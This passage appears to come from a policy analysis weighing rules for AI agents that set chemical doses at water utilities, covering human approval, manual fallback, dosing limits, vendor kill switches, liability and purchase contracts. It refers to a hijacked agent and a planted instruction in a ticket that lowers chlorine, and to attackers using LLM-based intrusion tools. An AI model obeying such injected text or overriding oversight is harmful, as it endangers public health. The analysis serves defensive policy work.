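Ben Green's objection that the human required by oversight rules may be a token one therefore seriously weakens the case for SB 833. It also weakens the advice of otherwise cautious engineers such as Bochman, who wants a qualified person in the loop for any AI action that can affect public health. At the water utility, this could mean 200 approvals a shift, and the control-room operator would miss most of the malicious requests.

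The objection is much weaker against requirements for disconnection and manual fallback. Fallback needs skill, but an inspector can watch staff demonstrate it. Bochman thinks that many water utilities can still run by hand for long periods, an ability he says the electricity sector has largely lost. He proposes a series of drills: a day without SCADA, a week without power and a month without AI. Few utilities could spare the staff for the month-long drill very often, but even the one-day drill would show whether anyone on the night shift knows how to dose chlorine with a test kit.

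Another objection is that fixed rules will become outdated. Dewhirst raises this objection to cybersecurity rules in general, since threats and technology change quickly. The objection holds for any rule that names a product or a type of filter, because new attacks can quickly make that product or filter useless.

Rules about the physical process last much longer than rules about models. The US minimum for disinfectant in water leaving a treatment plant dates from 1989, and it applies whether a person, a PLC or a language model chooses the dose. A legislature could put the limit on physical harm in the law and leave the tests for models to a standard that a regulator can revise. NERC took ten years to adapt its standards to virtualisation, so the law should not depend on the standard being revised quickly.

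### Who bears the loss

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. If a water utility skimps on safeguards for the AI agent that controls its chemical dosing and then has to shut off the water, the utility loses some sales and pays for repairs. Its customers lose much more, because restaurants close, factories stop and hospitals have to bring in water by tanker.

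Dewhirst cites an estimate that one day without water service across the United States could cost $122 billion in economic activity, or about $360 per person. A proportional share for a town of 50,000 people would be $18 million.

Suppose that the shutdown costs the utility itself $1 million, and that a dosing limit with regular tests costs $20,000 a year. Suppose too that these controls prevent a one-day shutdown that would otherwise have a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The expected savings per year are

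utility: 0.005 × $1 million = $5,000

customers: 0.005 × $18 million = $90,000.

A utility that considered only its own accounts would not spend $20,000 to save $5,000, although the town as a whole would save $95,000.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and nobody knows the chance of a shutdown. Dividing a national estimate by population probably exaggerates the local loss, because neighbouring towns can send water and take over some business. If the customers' loss were a tenth as large, the total saving would be $14,000 and the controls would not be worth their price even for the town. The externality argument therefore supports cheap controls much better than expensive ones.

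A publicly owned utility can face the same problem, even though its customers are also its owners and could vote to pay for safer water. In practice, they see their bills but not how an agent is configured. Dewhirst names the pressure to keep rates affordable as a major reason why utilities with less money neglect cybersecurity.

His evidence also suggests a different explanation for underinvestment, that utilities lack people and money rather than motives. In a 2021 survey, 55% of responding utilities called cybersecurity a high priority, but only about 25% took part in exercises that simulate an attack. AWWA likewise calls water utilities "historically under-resourced". Staffing can be an obstacle even when help is cheap, because a utility with nobody to read threat warnings gains little from receiving them. WaterISAC, which sends such warnings, charges systems serving fewer than 3,300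 people as little as $125 a year for membership, yet only about 1% of water and wastewater systems belong.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A utility that could afford a dosing limit but has no reason to buy one needs a rule requiring it. If a utility wants a limit but has no engineer, a fine would leave it with less money to hire one. Both kinds of utility exist, so a mandate without funding or technical help would work mainly at the larger ones.

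Ewbank notes in HSToday that Booz Allen Hamilton is launching defences against AI-driven attacks although no rule obliges its customers to buy them. She takes this as a sign that industry has moved ahead of regulators, but it could equally mean that operators are willing to pay for protection without a law. The launch is weak evidence for either view, since it shows only that the seller hopes customers will buy.

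### The cost of compliance and of checking it

The forbidden-command test makes a fixed limit easy to inspect, but finding the agents is harder. California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used "high-risk" automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said no, which the Assembly committee found difficult to reconcile with their widespread use of AI. That survey concerned decisions about people, such as access to housing, but infrastructure operators could also under-report the agents in their control rooms. A rule is harder to avoid when it depends on something an inspector can check, such as which accounts can write to the SCADA system.

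Small utilities have the most sympathetic case against a mandate because they have fewer people to share the cost. Controls that cost $20,000 a year come to 40 cents per person in a town of 50,000 but $20 per person in a village of 1,000. Federal help is limited. Congress authorised $50 million a year for a programme that helps midsize and large drinking water systems prepare for cyberattacks and extreme weather, but the first round of grants offered only $9.5 million. Water systems also need an estimated $1.2 trillion of investment over two decades for other needs.

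With a loss of $360 per person and a 0.5% yearly chance of that loss, as estimated earlier, the controls would save the village's customers 1,000 × $360 × 0.005 = $1,800 a year. That does not justify spending $20,000. But an agent that can set the chlorine without the controls is unsafe, so the village should not give it write access unless a vendor can supply them far more cheaply. On these assumptions, and leaving out the utility's own losses, the controls pay for themselves only when a utility serves more than about 11,000 people.

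A mandate would therefore cost the village little if it lets utilities comply by keeping agents in an advisory role. But Bochman points out that small utilities have the most to gain from AI, because they are losing experienced staff and struggle to replace them. A rule that only large utilities can afford to follow would deny small ones some of that benefit. A limiter that works with common PLCs, tested once and sold to thousands of utilities, would help small utilities more than an exemption would.

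### Human approval and fast attacks

An override duty could also make a utility slower to defend itself. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, warns that attackers are using software built on language models to automate intrusions. CISA had responded to numerous incidents of this kind in the United States, some at critical infrastructure organisations. The tools use known methods to exploit known weaknesses, but they work faster and against more targets. If the law required a person to approve every action of a defensive AI agent, an attacker might complete an intrusion before the agent could respond.

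CISA tells organisations to decide how to contain an incident before it happens, and to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" when it does.

Suppose an intruder at the water utility needs 16 minutes to get from the office network to the control network, roughly the time the AI models took in Booz Allen Hamilton's laboratory. An alert appears after five minutes. If the shift worker then needs 25 minutes to reach a manager for approval and two minutes to close the connection between the networks, the connection closes 32 minutes after the intrusion began. If the worker already has approval, it closes after seven minutes, before the intruder reaches the control network.

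CISA's advice refers to authorised users, so a person still closes the connection. A utility could reasonably let software act alone for a few actions that do little harm when they are mistaken, such as blocking the dosing agent's account and returning the setpoint to 1.0. Stopping the chlorine pump should not be one of them, because an attacker could then stop the chlorine by setting off a false alarm. Containment can itself do harm, so staff need the testing to know that the plant runs properly after each action.

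At least for defensive agents, the speed objection therefore defeats a rule like SB 833's, which has a person review "any plan or action" before the agent carries it out. The objection does not apply to the ability to interrupt and disconnect an agent, which CISA's advice depends on.

TechNet and its allies raised a related objection to SB 833's reporting deadlines, arguing that staff would focus on filing a report when they should be dealing with the incident. A four-hour deadline could have that effect if staff had to explain the cause by then, but it would do little harm if they only had to send a short message that something had happened, with the explanation due weeks later.

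### The three duties judged separately

| Objection | Injection duty | Override duty | Documentation duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are rare | Lowers the priority | Lowers the priority | Weak, since an inventory is how anyone would find out |
| Fixed rules age | Strong against named filters, weak against limits on the process | Weak | Weak |
| The human may be a token one | Does not apply | Strong against routine approval, weak against disconnection | Supports recording how often reviewers catch planted errors |
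| Small utilities cannot pay | Moderate | Strong for manual fallback, which needs staff | Moderate, mainly because of the safety case |
| Approval slows defence | Does not apply | Strong against approval of every action | Applies to detailed reports with short deadlines |
| Vendors should do it | Right about the model, wrong about the plant | Mostly wrong | Right about model versions |

A duty to prevent prompt injection fails because no operator can meet it, and a duty to install particular filters would soon be out of date. These objections mostly do not apply to a duty to limit the harm an injection can cause. Its main weakness is that somebody competent has to choose the limits.

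The arguments support part of the override duty. Legislators have usually asked for human approval before an agent acts, which has the weakest evidence when requests are frequent. Disconnection and manual fallback have stronger evidence but get less political attention, perhaps because having a person approve each decision sounds more reassuring. Manual fallback is also the most expensive part for a small utility, which may have only one person on shift.

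**Documentation.** Logs and inventories don't directly protect anyone, so this duty is the easiest to dismiss as paperwork. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank's comment on AI agents in federal agencies, argues that auditability should be a design requirement from the start, not a compliance exercise afterwards. This suits a dosing agent, because software between the agent and the plant can easily write the log. A participant in the workshop held by Crichton and colleagues said that executives pass responsibility for AI risk around like a hot potato. An inventory that names the person responsible for each agent would make this harder.

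Opponents are right that the records are sensitive. TechNet feared that a state database of incidents would attract foreign attackers. Dewhirst's association wants utilities to keep their existing risk assessments in-house and send the EPA only a certificate. SB 833 would have exempted its yearly summaries from California's public records law. Inspecting the records on site would meet most of these concerns.

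### Banning write access

A legislature could avoid most of these questions by forbidding AI agents to change settings at all. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for control engineers, proposes "bright-line criteria" for AI in infrastructure. As Bochman quotes it, the society would not permit generative AI to exercise autonomous control where the consequences could be serious, but would let it advise a person who makes the final decision. Its reason is that a language model can respond differently to the same input.

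A ban on AI agents controlling equipment would be the simplest rule to inspect. The water utility's manager would delete the agent's SCADA account, and the control-room operator would enter each setpoint by hand. The vendor would have to sell a version that only gives advice. RLTune, which reads no text, could continue to operate if the ban covered only generative AI.

The attacker would also change tactics and use the agent's advice to target the control-room operator. If tired staff enter whatever the agent recommends, the ban would not stop an instruction in a ticket from reaching the pump. The dosing limit on the agent's account would not apply to staff commands. A ban could therefore leave the water less safe than a well-limited agent would, unless the utility also limited routine changes by staff. A ban makes most sense where nobody can define a safe range, or where the utility has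 no one competent to do so.

### A duty to limit the worst case

Under this duty, the agent may send commands to the process, but the operator must show that even a fully hijacked agent cannot cause a specified harm. Bochman recommends a similar approach, based on Cyber-informed Engineering, a method he helped develop at Idaho National Laboratory. Before an AI system can influence a physical process, engineers should ask which physical safeguard prevents a catastrophe if the AI is wrong. For chemical dosing, he wants equipment that cannot exceed a set feed rate.

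A physical maximum is harder to get right than it sounds. Suppose the plant treats 10 million litres a day and the engineers want no more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the US limit for the yearly average. They install a pump that can deliver at most

10,000,000 litres × 4 mg = 40 kg a day.

At night, when the flow falls to a third, the same pump at full speed would produce 12 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A maximum also does not protect against too little chlorine, which is the greater danger in the ticket attack. The utility still needs a minimum setpoint in the PLC and an independent analyser, so it must trust some software. Bochman holds that no software guardrail can replace a mechanical one where failure would harm the public. However, a simple program that the agent cannot alter may be the best safeguard available for a minimum dose.

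This duty would mainly change the work of engineers, who would choose the range, test it with the agent's credentials and test it again after changes to the plant. The agent's vendor would need to change little.

### Duties on vendors

Water utilities did not build the models and cannot repair them. A regulator could supervise the handful of leading AI developers far more cheaply than tens of thousands of utilities. Corman's testimony gives another reason to look at suppliers. He describes control equipment that was never meant for the internet, is hard to patch and often lacks the basic features needed to configure it securely. He says the staff who run it have minimal cybersecurity training.

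Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies.

An order to shut down a model would simultaneously affect every utility that used it. If the order came at three in the morning, a water utility would need a known good setpoint and somebody able to run the plant without the agent. A vendor's kill switch therefore makes the operator's fallback more important. It would not stop an open-weight model running on the utility's own computer, because the developer has no access to that computer.

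Vendors are better placed than operators to publish results from adaptive tests, announce model changes in advance, keep old versions available for investigators and supply software that holds each proposal until a person releases it. But no AI developer can know that 0.8 milligrams per litre is safe in one town and too low in the next, so the duty to choose the limit has to stay with the operator or an engineer it hires.

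### Liability and insurance

Courts could make the utility or its vendor pay for the harm an agent causes, and leave each to decide how to prevent it. In the example of the 50,000-person town, a utility liable for the full $18 million would save an expected $95,000 a year by spending $20,000, so it would have a financial reason to adopt the dosing limit even without a mandate. An insurer might also require the limit as a condition of cover.

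Bochman writes that existing insurance policies, including cyber insurance, were not designed for the risks of generative AI, and that no framework settles who pays when an AI system's mistake causes a $50 million water main break. He says the utility currently bears all of the risk, by which he means that the vendor bears none. Customers also bear much of it, because they can lose their water supply.

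Liability also depends on finding the cause. An injected ticket, bad data and an ordinary model error can all lead to the same setpoint, and Bochman thinks the industry is far from being able to tell them apart reliably. Without a log of what the agent read, a court would have to guess. Insurers also struggle to set premiums, because they have no confirmed incident from which to estimate losses. A small utility could not pay $18 million whatever a court decided, so the threat of liability would influence it less than that figure suggests.

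If these mechanisms matured, the utility's finance director and insurer would act first, followed by the vendor's lawyers. A documentation duty would speed this up, so anyone who would rather rely on the courts than on detailed technical rules has a reason to support compulsory logs.

### Conditions in purchase contracts

A utility can already demand protection when it buys an agent. Bochman suggests contracts that state what happens when the system gives harmful advice, open its model, training data and updates to scrutiny, and guarantee the utility's right to audit, override and disconnect it. He advises utilities not to buy from a vendor that cannot explain what happens when its model fails and who is liable. The EPA's checklist for judging vendors' cybersecurity before a purchase could include the same questions.

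A town with 12 utility employees has little power to negotiate with a software company, but the country's large water and wastewater utilities have more. There are about 500 of them, according to Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association, whom Bochman cites. If the large utilities agreed on standard terms, vendors might find it easier to offer everyone the same product. Congress or a state could add pressure by giving grants only for systems that meet those terms. Neither measure would affect a utility that builds its own agent on an open-weight model, or one that receives an agent in an update to software it bought years ago.

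| Option | What changes at the water utility | Who acts differently | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on write access | Staff enter every setpoint | Utility manager, vendor | Staff may accept whatever the agent advises |
| Duty to limit the worst case | Equipment outside the agent enforces a safe range | Plant engineer | Needs somebody competent to choose the range |
| Vendor duties | The agent resists injection better, and its maker reports changes | AI developer, software supplier | The vendor does not know the local water |
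| Liability and insurance | The insurer asks for tests and logs | Finance director, insurer | Causes are hard to prove, and small utilities cannot pay |
| Purchase conditions | The contract guarantees a way to disconnect the agent | Purchasing staff, vendor | Small buyers have little influence |

Purchase conditions are the only option in the table that utilities could adopt immediately, without action by a legislature, a court or an insurer. They also prepare utilities for the other options. A later safety duty is cheaper to meet if the contract already gives the utility its logs and a way to disconnect the agent. A utility that signs without those terms may have to buy both from the same vendor once the law requires them.
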